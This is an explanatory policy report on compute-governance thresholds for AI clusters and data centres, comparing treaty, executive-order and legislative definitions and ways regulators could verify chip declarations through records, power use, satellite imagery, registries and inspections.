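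The 2023 executive order's threshold of 10^20 operations a second was about 6,300 times higher than the draft treaty's. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers are exactly at the treaty's limit, and a third server in the same building would exceed it, as would seven GB200s. The draft also sets a limit of 1,280 gigabytes on accelerator memory, so ten H200s would be covered even though their peak speed is the same as that of ten H100s. Officials may also count hardware that was not designed for AI but works well for it, so a gaming café with 48 RTX 4090s could be treated as having a covered cluster.

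Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they are networked to work on the same job. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. The same-job test covers linked sites at any network speed, which avoids having to choose a minimum, but an inspector can't tell whether chips meet it by looking at cables.

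The requirements would go far beyond those in the executive order. Each government would have 120 days to find the covered clusters in its territory, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they connect. Governments would update it at least every 90 days. To move chips, they would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction.

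Owners of large data centres could keep their chips where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move theirs into a larger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for such a treaty yet, and call their numbers best guesses.

### Is 16 too low?

A critic in an online discussion of the draft objected that 16 chips could not produce anything like a leading model. If 16 H100s ran at half their 16-bit peak, which the critic rounded to 10^15 operations a second per chip, the largest known training run, of about 5 × 10^26 operations, would take

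$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{0.5 \times 16 \times 10^{15}} = 6.25 \times 10^{10} \text{ seconds} \approx 1{,}980 \text{ years}$$

The critic suggested a limit of about 64 chips. Even if better algorithms cut the operations needed tenfold, 64 H100s would take about 50 years to train an equivalent model. Memory is also an obstacle, because the weights of DeepSeek-V3 alone take up about 1,340 gigabytes at 16 bits, more than the treaty's limit.

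The disagreement is partly about precision, since training at 8 bits would halve the time, but mostly about which training run the limit should prevent. The treaty bans runs above 10^24 operations, which is 1/500 of the largest known run. The table assumes 8-bit training at half of peak speed, as Scher and colleagues do.

| H100s | Time to 10^22 operations | Time to 10^24 | Time to 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
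| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 1,000 years |
| 64 | 1.8 days | 6 months | 250 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 16 years |

An owner with 16 undeclared chips could therefore carry out runs that need approval, but would take a long time to reach the size the treaty bans. With 1,000 chips, the owner could reach that size in under two weeks.

Scher and colleagues set the ban at 10^24 operations because nobody knows what size of training run would be dangerous, and because algorithms keep improving. They cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations would match today's largest run in less than six years. The cluster size that governments have to monitor would also fall threefold a year, from 16 chips to about five and then to two. The treaty would therefore also restrict research on better algorithms,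 which is probably its most controversial part.

Whether those research restrictions would work matters more than the choice between 16 chips and 64. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a fourfold increase in chips equals only about 15 months of progress, so either limit would soon be too high if the restrictions failed. If they held, 64 chips would still need 250 years to repeat today's largest run, and the critic's limit of 64 would be low enough for anyone who finds models of today's size acceptable. Scher and colleagues don't find them acceptable, and they want a margin for error.

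They also considered ordinary owners, but very few hobbyists would break the rule by accident, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Finding the clusters is a bigger problem. They think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A limit of 16 would therefore depend heavily on owners' honesty and on informers. One alternative they discuss would start with the largest sites, giving governments ten days to declare those above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those above 10,000. This would match the duty to declare to what inspectors can find, but it would give a dishonest government more time to hide chips.

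### Cloud companies as the responsible party

Scher and colleagues put the duties on governments, which would then have to impose them on every owner, while Heim and colleagues put them on the companies that supply computing power. Heim and colleagues propose four roles for these companies: protecting models from theft, keeping records of customers' use, verifying what customers tell regulators, and cutting off customers who break the rules. They compare these roles to the duties of airlines under aviation law, which include keeping passenger records, checking identities and sometimes refusing boarding.

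Providers could probably work out from data they already hold whether a customer is training a large model or only running one, and how much computing power the job has used. They cannot see what data the customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to its code and data. Heim and colleagues would extend the executive order's checks on foreign cloud customers to Americans who use computing power on the scale of the leading models. They warn that developers could move their work to places with less oversight unless other countries adopt similar rules.

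The scheme is weakest when the provider and the developer are the same company or close partners, as is often the case among leading AI companies. The duties would also cover internal use, but a company that checks its own training runs has little reason to report a violation.

California came close to putting some of these duties into law. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* defined a computing cluster in almost the same way as the executive order, as machines with a network of over 100 gigabits a second and a peak of at least 10^20 operations a second. But it covered any cluster that "can be used" to train AI, which removed the doubt over whether owners could leave out machines they used only to answer requests. It also omitted the order's condition that the machines be in a single data centre.

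According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, an operator's duties would have applied when a customer used enough computing power to train one of the very large models that the bill regulated. The operator would have had to collect basic information about the customer and assess whether it intended to train such a model. It would also have had to be able to shut down the machines used for that training, according to a California Assembly analysis. The state's Attorney General would have enforced the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

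A cloud company with 120,000 H100s, which have a combined peak of 1.2 × 10^20 operations a second at 16 bits, would have had to check a customer that rented most of them for training, but not one that rented 500 for a search engine. A competitor with a single cluster of 50,000 H100s would not have had to check anyone, because its peak was below 10^20 operations a second even at 8 bits. Yet a customer could have used that cluster to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 58 days, at 16 bits and 40% of peak speed. A rule for operators that is meant to find large training runs therefore needs a capacity threshold below 10^20 operations a second, or no threshold at all.

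### Conditions in a lease

President Biden tried another approach in Executive Order 14141, signed six days before he left office. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), directed the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each on federal land where companies could build "frontier AI data centers" and run them at full capacity by the end of 2027. It defined these as data centres that could, "within a reasonable time frame", develop a model that roughly matched the best of its time in performance or in the computing power used to train it.

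This definition has no number, so nobody would have had to update it. It would be too vague for a law with penalties, because an owner couldn't tell whether its site qualified. It could work in a lease, because the government and the tenant both know which site the lease covers.

The lease terms went well beyond reporting. Tenants would have had to:

- follow federal standards for physical security and cybersecurity, including for model weights;
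- sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body, to help it evaluate models developed or run at the site;
- report who had invested in the site and in the models on it;
- buy enough new clean power to match the data centre's use hour by hour;
- plan how to offer spare computing power to start-ups and small firms.

The government would have imposed these conditions as a landlord, so it did not need to stretch the Defense Production Act, as the 2023 order arguably had. But the conditions would not have applied to anyone who built on private land.

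President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025 through Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). In an accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House objected to the old order's diversity and climate requirements. The revocation also ended the order's security and model-testing conditions.

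The new order still offers federal land for data centres. Projects that pass its threshold of 100 megawatts of new load are eligible for loans, grants, tax incentives and quicker environmental reviews. Developers therefore gain by passing the threshold, whereas under a reporting rule or a cap they gain by staying below it.

### Rules set in megawatts

Most of the rules that apply to large data centres, or soon may, have nothing to do with what AI models can do.

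| Measure | Threshold | Who must act | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment | Owners and operators | Annual report on energy and water use | In force |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | 1 megawatt, or 10 for a company's own data centre | Operators | Manage security risks and report serious incidents | Still a bill in mid-2026 |
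| New York bill S9960 | 5 megawatts | Developers | Disclose plans and hold hearings before building | Dead by February 2025 |
| US Senate bill S.5054 | 25 megawatts | Operators | Report on electricity, water and backup power | Introduced July 2026 |

The European and British thresholds measure the power that the computing equipment needs, excluding cooling. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes the British measure, rated IT load, as the power supply to installed equipment during normal operation. The UK government says officials will be able to adjust the scope as technology and risks change. The British legislation was still a bill on 30 June 2026, according to the government's *Summary of the Bill*. In *Regulating data centres*, the law firm Gowling WLG expected it to become law later in the year, but said that the duties would start only after further legislation.

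The *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (S.5054), a U.S. Senate bill by Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, would require data centre operators to file estimates at least 180 days before a new site opens. They would then report each year on monthly electricity and water use, peak demand, power contracts and backup generators. The Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency would publish the reports online. Fines could reach $50,000 a day for negligence and $100,000 a day for deliberately failing to report. Operators would not have to report on data centres that serve only the federal government.

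The bill would also override confidentiality agreements that stop a utility from giving officials the required information, and let officials question utilities directly. Officials would then have a source other than the operator. But the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) pointed out that the bill names no federal regulator to collect the fines, and considered it unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended.

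The threshold covers a data centre whose "power demand" is 25 megawatts or more, but doesn't specify whether that means the year's highest demand, the average or the contracted amount. An earlier bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) in March, specified peak demand and called for projections at least five years ahead. Other senators have chosen 50 megawatts. Senator Adam Schiff's bill on energy costs uses peak demand above that level, according to the news site PYMNTS. *Protecting Communities from Data Center Impacts*, a discussion draft from Senator Markey's office, would let the Federal Communications Commission add rules against circumvention. Without such rules, a company could split a 60-megawatt project into two 30-megawatt ones.

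State bills vary even more. The New York bill set a threshold of 5 megawatts but also called for annual reports from sites as small as a single rack, according to *US state drafts plan for data center regulations* (2025) from the Uptime Institute, which advises the industry. Only five of the bill's 29 reporting items matched EU requirements. Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026) lists bills pending in March 2026, including one in Colorado that would require annual reports from June 2028 and one in California that would require owners to estimate their water use before applying for a business licence. A company with sites in several states might have to report different facts about each.

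### From megawatts to operations a second

To convert a power threshold into computing power, one needs the power that each chip uses, including its share of the server, and the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE). PUE is the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment:

$$\text{peak speed} = \frac{\text{site power}}{\text{PUE} \times \text{power per chip}} \times \text{peak speed per chip}$$

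A site that draws 25 megawatts with a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.25 has 20 megawatts for computing. NVIDIA rates its eight-chip H100 server at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. The site can run about 15,700 H100s, with a peak of 1.6 × 10^19 operations a second at 16 bits. A rack of 72 GB200s draws 145 kilowatts, or about 2 kilowatts per chip, so the site can run only 9,900 GB200s. But each GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the site's peak is higher, at 2.5 × 10^19 operations a second.

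The next table does the same for other thresholds, treating the American thresholds as the site's total demand. Peaks are in 16-bit operations per second.

| Threshold | H100s | Peak with H100s | GB200s | Peak with GB200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megawatt of computing equipment | 780 | 7.8 × 10^17 | 500 | 1.2 × 10^18 |
| 25 megawatts in total | 15,700 | 1.6 × 10^19 | 9,900 | 2.5 × 10^19 |
| 50 megawatts in total | 31,400 | 3.1 × 10^19 | 19,900 | 5.0 × 10^19 |
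| 100 megawatts in total | 62,700 | 6.2 × 10^19 | 39,700 | 9.9 × 10^19 |

A 100-megawatt facility can run less than half of the 140,000 H100s that the chips' own power use would allow, because servers and cooling also need power. Real sites may fit somewhat more chips than the table shows, because servers rarely all draw their maximum power at once.

A site with a peak of 10^20 operations a second would draw 161 megawatts with H100s or 101 megawatts with GB200s. A power threshold of 150 megawatts would cover the site with H100s and miss the one with GB200s, although both have the same peak. A cluster at the treaty's limit of 16 H100s would draw about 25 kilowatts with cooling, a thousandth of the threshold in S.5054, so no rule written for the electricity grid would help to find clusters that small.

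### More computing for the same power

A fixed power threshold allows more computing each year because chips do more operations per watt. The GB200 does 1.6 times as many 16-bit operations per watt as the H100. According to Epoch AI, computing power at record-breaking sites has grown 3.3-fold a year and electrical capacity about 2.3-fold, which implies that computing power per megawatt has risen about 1.4-fold a year. If that continued, a site just under 25 megawatts could pass 10^20 operations a second about four years after the GB200 site in the table.

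To keep the same amount of computing below the threshold, Congress would have to cut it by about 30% a year, from 25 megawatts to about 6 after four years. Each cut would cover more data centres with no connection to AI. An energy rule would not need these cuts, because a 25-megawatt facility puts the same load on the grid whatever its chips can do.

The same threshold in megawatts is stricter for owners of less efficient chips. A 25-megawatt site with Huawei's CloudMatrix systems would have less than half the peak speed of one with GB200s.

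### Sites that do no AI work

S.5054's reporting duty applies to data centres that process bank payments as well as those that train AI models. This makes sense for a bill about electricity and water, but an official could not tell from a report of 25 megawatts whether the site's AI capacity was zero or 2.5 × 10^19 operations a second.

The bill does define an "AI data center" in a separate part on taxes, which would deny these sites an early write-off for new equipment. To qualify, a building must have at least one graphics processor, and at least 20% of the building must be "used for developing or operating artificial intelligence". There is no minimum size, so a small server building could count. King & Spalding note that the bill does not explain how to calculate the 20%.

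It matters how AI's share of a site is measured, because AI racks use so much power. Suppose a site has 100 racks of equal size. Ten are GB200 racks at 145 kilowatts each, and the other 90 hold ordinary servers at 10 kilowatts each. The AI racks take up 10% of the rack space but use 62% of the power for computing, so the site counts as an AI data centre if the share is measured by power but not if it is measured by rack space. A high rating for green building design would also exclude the site from the definition, even if every rack ran AI.

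An AI regulator could still use the disclosure bill's 25-megawatt threshold to decide which sites to ask about. Operators would already be reporting peak demand and PUE, so officials could estimate the power available for computing. If Congress added the number and type of AI chips to the form, officials could also calculate peak speed and check whether the declared chips were consistent with the site's electricity use. The chip data would need to stay out of the published version, since the bill would otherwise put a list of the country's largest AI clusters online.

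## How could a regulator check what a facility contains?

Officials have to trust an owner's list of the AI chips at a site unless they can compare it with other evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, separates checking that declarations are true from checking that they are complete. Completeness is harder to check because officials don't know where to inspect if an owner declares nothing. Baker and colleagues also expect a dishonest owner to look for the weakest check, so the scheme is only about as reliable as that check.

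### The owner's own records

A declaration is the easiest evidence to obtain and can cover the most, including the location, the type and number of chips, the network and the users. In an April 2026 survey of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware, Ansari rates cloud companies' billing and usage records "currently deployable", the highest of four grades. However, these records cover only each company's own machines, so they exclude chips that a developer runs for itself.

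Ansari reports that software using providers' data on power, network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. Even at that accuracy, most of its alarms can be false if training is rare. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, 20 of them training runs, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would flag 19 training runs and 49 other jobs, so almost three-quarters of its alarms would be false. Nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who try to disguise their jobs.

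### Sales, permits and electricity

Chip makers know what they sold and to whom, so officials can learn the type of chip from them. Outsiders can only estimate it. Epoch AI usually infers a site's chips from what its owner bought, assuming that about three months pass between sale and use, according to its *Methodology*.

Public estimates of chip sales are poor. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cites figures for H100 and H200 production up to the end of 2024 that range from 2.5 million to 4.5 million. The difference is enough chips for about 20 clusters at the 2023 executive order's threshold. A regulator that could demand the maker's sales records would avoid most of this error, but Google puts most of its chips into its own data centres, so there is often no sale to record. Officials would have to get information about those chips from the factories that make them. Few factories would be involved,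 since Ansari counts fewer than two dozen worldwide that could make advanced chips in 2023.

Customs records take little effort to analyse, but they show only that goods crossed a border. The mismatch between Malaysian and Chinese figures for servers gave investigators a reason to look further, but it could not show which building to search.

Local permits identify specific buildings. American data centres normally need air-quality permits for their diesel backup generators, and the applications list the number and capacity of the generators, sometimes with blueprints. Operators already have to file these applications, so a regulator could use them at almost no extra cost. However, Epoch AI finds that the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup power than their peak demand, so generator capacity can understate that demand. Plans also change, as when Microsoft paused the second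 phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025. Some local governments don't publish permits.

Officials can check an owner's declaration by calculating how much power the declared chips should need and comparing it with the site's electricity meter reading. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* multiplies the chips' own power by 2.03 to allow for processors, switches and storage, then by a PUE of 1.10 for AI sites in 2025. A site with 50,000 declared H100s at 700 watts each should therefore need at most 78 megawatts. If the meter shows an average of 90 megawatts, either the site contains other equipment or the declaration is incomplete.

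A low power reading is harder to interpret because data centres typically average 60–80% of their capacity, according to Epoch AI. A site that averages 120 megawatts could therefore have a capacity of 150 to 200 megawatts. Ansari says that electricity use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other work such as climate simulation, and knows of no published study that measures how often power-based detection raises a false alarm.

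### From cooling towers to chips

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a large AI site needs cooling equipment that is usually visible from above. Epoch AI looks for this equipment in satellite images, along with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Free images are detailed enough to show land clearing and new roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres. Epoch AI sometimes adds drone video and thermal images to determine whether a site is running.

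One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, gives them a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to 212 megawatts under standard conversions.

The next step is to work out the power available for computing:

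$$\text{computing power supply} = \frac{\text{cooling capacity}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI's *Methodology* doesn't give a value, but it must be between 1 and the peak PUE, which Epoch AI sets at 1.2 for companies like Google. That puts the supply between 175 and 210 megawatts, or at 191 megawatts if the overhead is 1.1.

The amount of computing that 191 megawatts can support depends on the chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts across the whole site, or about 840 per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 81,000 on 170 megawatts for the site in Inner Mongolia, or about 480 per megawatt. (The 81,000 is lower than the 100,000 implied by a 7% share of Colossus 2's capacity in late November.) The table applies these ratios to the Omaha building, along with NVIDIA's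 server specifications and Epoch AI's 14% allowance for other computing equipment. Epoch AI expects its estimates of computing power supply to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time, and the last column applies that factor.

| If the building held | H100-equivalents at 8 bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, as at Horinger | 91,000 | 65,000–127,000 |
| H100s | 131,000 | 94,000–184,000 |
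| Google's mix, as at Omaha | 160,000 | 115,000–225,000 |
| GB200s | 210,000 | 150,000–294,000 |

Every figure is above 50,500 H100-equivalents, the executive order's threshold at 8-bit precision. An official could therefore be fairly confident that a building like this met it, even without knowing which chips were inside. But the official could not tell whether an owner who declared 130,000 H100-equivalents had 200,000. The building might also hold far fewer, because an owner can install cooling before the chips arrive.

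The cooling model has performed well so far. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as one based on a known number of chips, the model's result was between 77% and 118% of that figure. But Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those figures, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Product specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two. Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned that it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside.

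Combining several sources helps in estimating a facility's power use. For each building at Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates between 139 and 190 megawatts, and it settled on 147. An agency that wanted to repeat this work would have to train its own analysts. The Federation of American Scientists notes in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to read the images, and that SemiAnalysis sells its own model privately.

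### How much outsiders find

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* relied mostly on information that owners had made public. Its researchers ran automated Google searches for each 12-day period from January 2019 to March 2025, and used a language model to search more than 20,000 web pages for named systems. They combined the roughly 2,500 possible mentions this produced with existing lists and checked them by hand. The resulting dataset covered an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

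The dataset's coverage depended heavily on which companies wanted publicity. It included about 43% of the chips that Meta reportedly owned and none of Apple's. It had 20–37% of all NVIDIA H100s and H200s but less than 4% of Google's chips. The paper's explanation is that NVIDIA sells to many customers and gains from announcing their projects, while Google has little reason to describe machines that only it uses.

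Satellite images and permits provide information that does not depend on what owners choose to announce. Epoch AI estimates that its newer database, which uses both, covered 45% of global AI computing capacity on 6 November 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. By late November it listed 99 sites. The two projects define their totals differently, so the improvement is hard to measure exactly.

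Most of the owners of the facilities behind Epoch AI's error rates were not trying to hide them. Baker and colleagues, who examine the case of governments that are determined to conceal violations, treat satellite images and public information only as supplements to stronger checks. Epoch AI's error rates are therefore a reasonable guide for a domestic reporting law, but are probably too low for a treaty between rivals.

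### Inside the building

Inspectors can count chips, read serial numbers and see how the machines are connected. Ansari rates inspection as deployable now because it needs no new technology. However, inspections are labour-intensive, and a visit shows only what was there that day.

Inspectors could check a random sample of racks instead of opening every one. At 32 chips to a rack, a declared cluster of 100,000 H100s fills 3,125 racks. If 1% of the racks differ from the declaration, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This works only if the inspectors choose the racks themselves and can recognise a discrepancy. It would not detect racks in a building they don't know about.

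A regulator should inspect a facility again after the first visit, even if the chips are the same, because a better network may turn poorly connected chips into a training cluster. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, an owner can upgrade an inadequate network for roughly 10–20% of a system's total cost.

An inspector can learn almost nothing about what the chips are computing by looking at the racks. Staff know more, and Baker and colleagues suggest interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers, both of which could start with little preparation. How well these measures work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

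### Registries and reports from the chips

A chip registry would give each advanced chip an identity and track it from the factory to its destruction. Regulators would use these records to check what companies declare about their clusters, not to limit what anyone may buy. Suppose a maker's records show that a company received 100,000 chips, and the company declares 60,000 at one site and 30,000 at another. Officials can ask about the other 10,000, which may be in a warehouse, sold or broken. Baker and colleagues think a registry would make verification easier but is not strictly necessary. A registry that began today would need the makers' old sales records, or it would miss millions of chips already in use.

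Location checks would show whether a chip is roughly where the registry lists it. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the signed answer. No signal travels faster than light, so

$$\text{distance} \leq \frac{\text{speed of light} \times \text{round-trip time}}{2}$$

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres away. It cannot be in China, but it could be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. A slow response proves little, because the network may be busy. Timing responses suits export controls better than facility rules, because it can rule out a country but can't tell two neighbouring buildings apart. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

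| Measure | What it could establish | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records | Customers, chip-hours, rough type of job | Currently deployable |
| Power monitoring | A large electrical load | Currently deployable for rough detection |
| Trade data | Movement between countries | Currently deployable |
| Inspection | Number and type of chips | Currently deployable |
| Chip registry | Who should hold each chip | Near-term |
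| Location checks in software | Rough region of a chip | Near-term |
| Secure counters in chips | Number of operations done | Requires research and development |
| Proof of training | Which computation produced a model | Requires research and development |

The ratings describe technical readiness. A measure can be deployable without any law that requires it.

The H100 already has counters for the operations it performs, but NVIDIA designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering by an owner who wants to lower the count. One proposal would instead spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with about 40,000 transistors, for a total of 400 million, or 0.5% of the transistors in an H100. The delay is a bigger obstacle than the extra silicon. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to become common enough,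 or five and a half to eight years in total.

For chips already in use, Baker and colleagues describe external devices: network taps, which would intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that would compare a cluster's power use with its declared work. They expect both these devices and checks inside the chips to remain open to circumvention until researchers make substantial progress. The UK's AI Security Institute has already piloted private safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, using chip features that let one party test another's model without seeing it. But Baker and colleagues warn that attackers could probably break the current versions of these features.

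### Why smaller clusters are harder to check

Most of the evidence described so far, such as permits, substations, cooling towers and news reports, comes from large sites. As clusters get smaller, their power use becomes hard to distinguish from that of ordinary buildings, and there are more places to check. The last column of this table divides the world's estimated stock of AI chips in December 2025 by the cluster size. The real number of clusters would be lower.

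| Cluster size in H100s | Site power | Most clusters possible |
|---|---|---|
| 101,000 | 161 megawatts | 155 |
| 10,000 | 16 megawatts | 1,570 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 megawatts | 15,700 |
| 16 | 25 kilowatts | 981,000 |

Epoch AI says its method of tracking sites from outside is weaker below 100 megawatts, and that it may never discover many sites of that size. A site at the executive order's threshold would draw about 101 megawatts with GB200s, so even that threshold was close to the point where the method becomes weaker. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to uses of thousands of chips over several months.

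Training runs can also use too little electricity to notice. BLOOM, an openly published language model from 2022, took about 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train, 58 times the level at which the draft superintelligence treaty would require approval. Ansari reports that the training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. That is less than a thousandth of the electricity supply for computing at Google's Omaha site.

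A registration threshold of 16 chips could still be useful, since honest owners would register and officials could check the registrations against sales records. But failing to spot hidden clusters of that size in satellite images would not show that none exist. A domestic regulator could set a low threshold for declarations and a higher one for routine inspections, so that inspectors spend their time where they are most likely to find problems.

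Whatever the threshold, checks need to detect violations smaller than the rule is meant to catch. Baker and colleagues point out that two violations, each too small to matter alone, could add up to one that does. If a rule is meant to catch 10,000 unaccounted-for chips, they suggest that the check on known sites and the search for hidden ones might each have to detect as few as 5,000.

### Secrecy, cost and penalties

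Officials need much less information to check that a cluster exists than to check how it is used. A declaration of ownership lists sites and chips, while a declaration of use may include a model's weights, training data and code, which are the most valuable things an AI company has. Baker and colleagues would check this material on secure machines that both sides trust and that release only a small result, such as pass or fail. They accept that an enemy could use a list of sites to choose military targets, but note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

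A regulator should collect as little as it can. Serial numbers, addresses and customers' names are more dangerous when combined, so it makes sense to store them separately and limit who can combine them. Sastry and colleagues recommend legal and procedural safeguards on any control over compute, because they worry about leaks of commercial secrets and about how much power such controls would give to whoever runs them. Publishing evidence can also lead to its removal. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* does not disclose the method used to find Chinese systems, because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had been censored or replaced with malware.

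For operators, declarations and registries mostly mean paperwork on machines they already track. Stopping a site costs far more. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Omaha site at $9 billion, about two-thirds of it for computing hardware. If that hardware lasts five years, it loses more than $3 million in value each day it stands idle. The largest fine in the Senate disclosure bill, for deliberately failing to report, is $100,000 a day. That is about 3% of the daily loss from idle hardware, so a company with something valuable to hide might choose to pay the fine.

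Penalties also have to allow for error. If an estimate based on cooling towers is 40% above an owner's declaration, the estimate could easily be wrong, so it justifies a question or a visit but not a fine. When findings are unclear, Baker and colleagues propose that officials first ask for an explanation and then investigate. If doubts remain, officials could then use more intrusive checks, temporary pauses and partial penalties. The rules could make refusal to cooperate a violation, so that an owner gains nothing by turning inspectors away. A cloud company that rents out the machines could be required to report customers' violations, and failure to do so would be evidence that it was involved.
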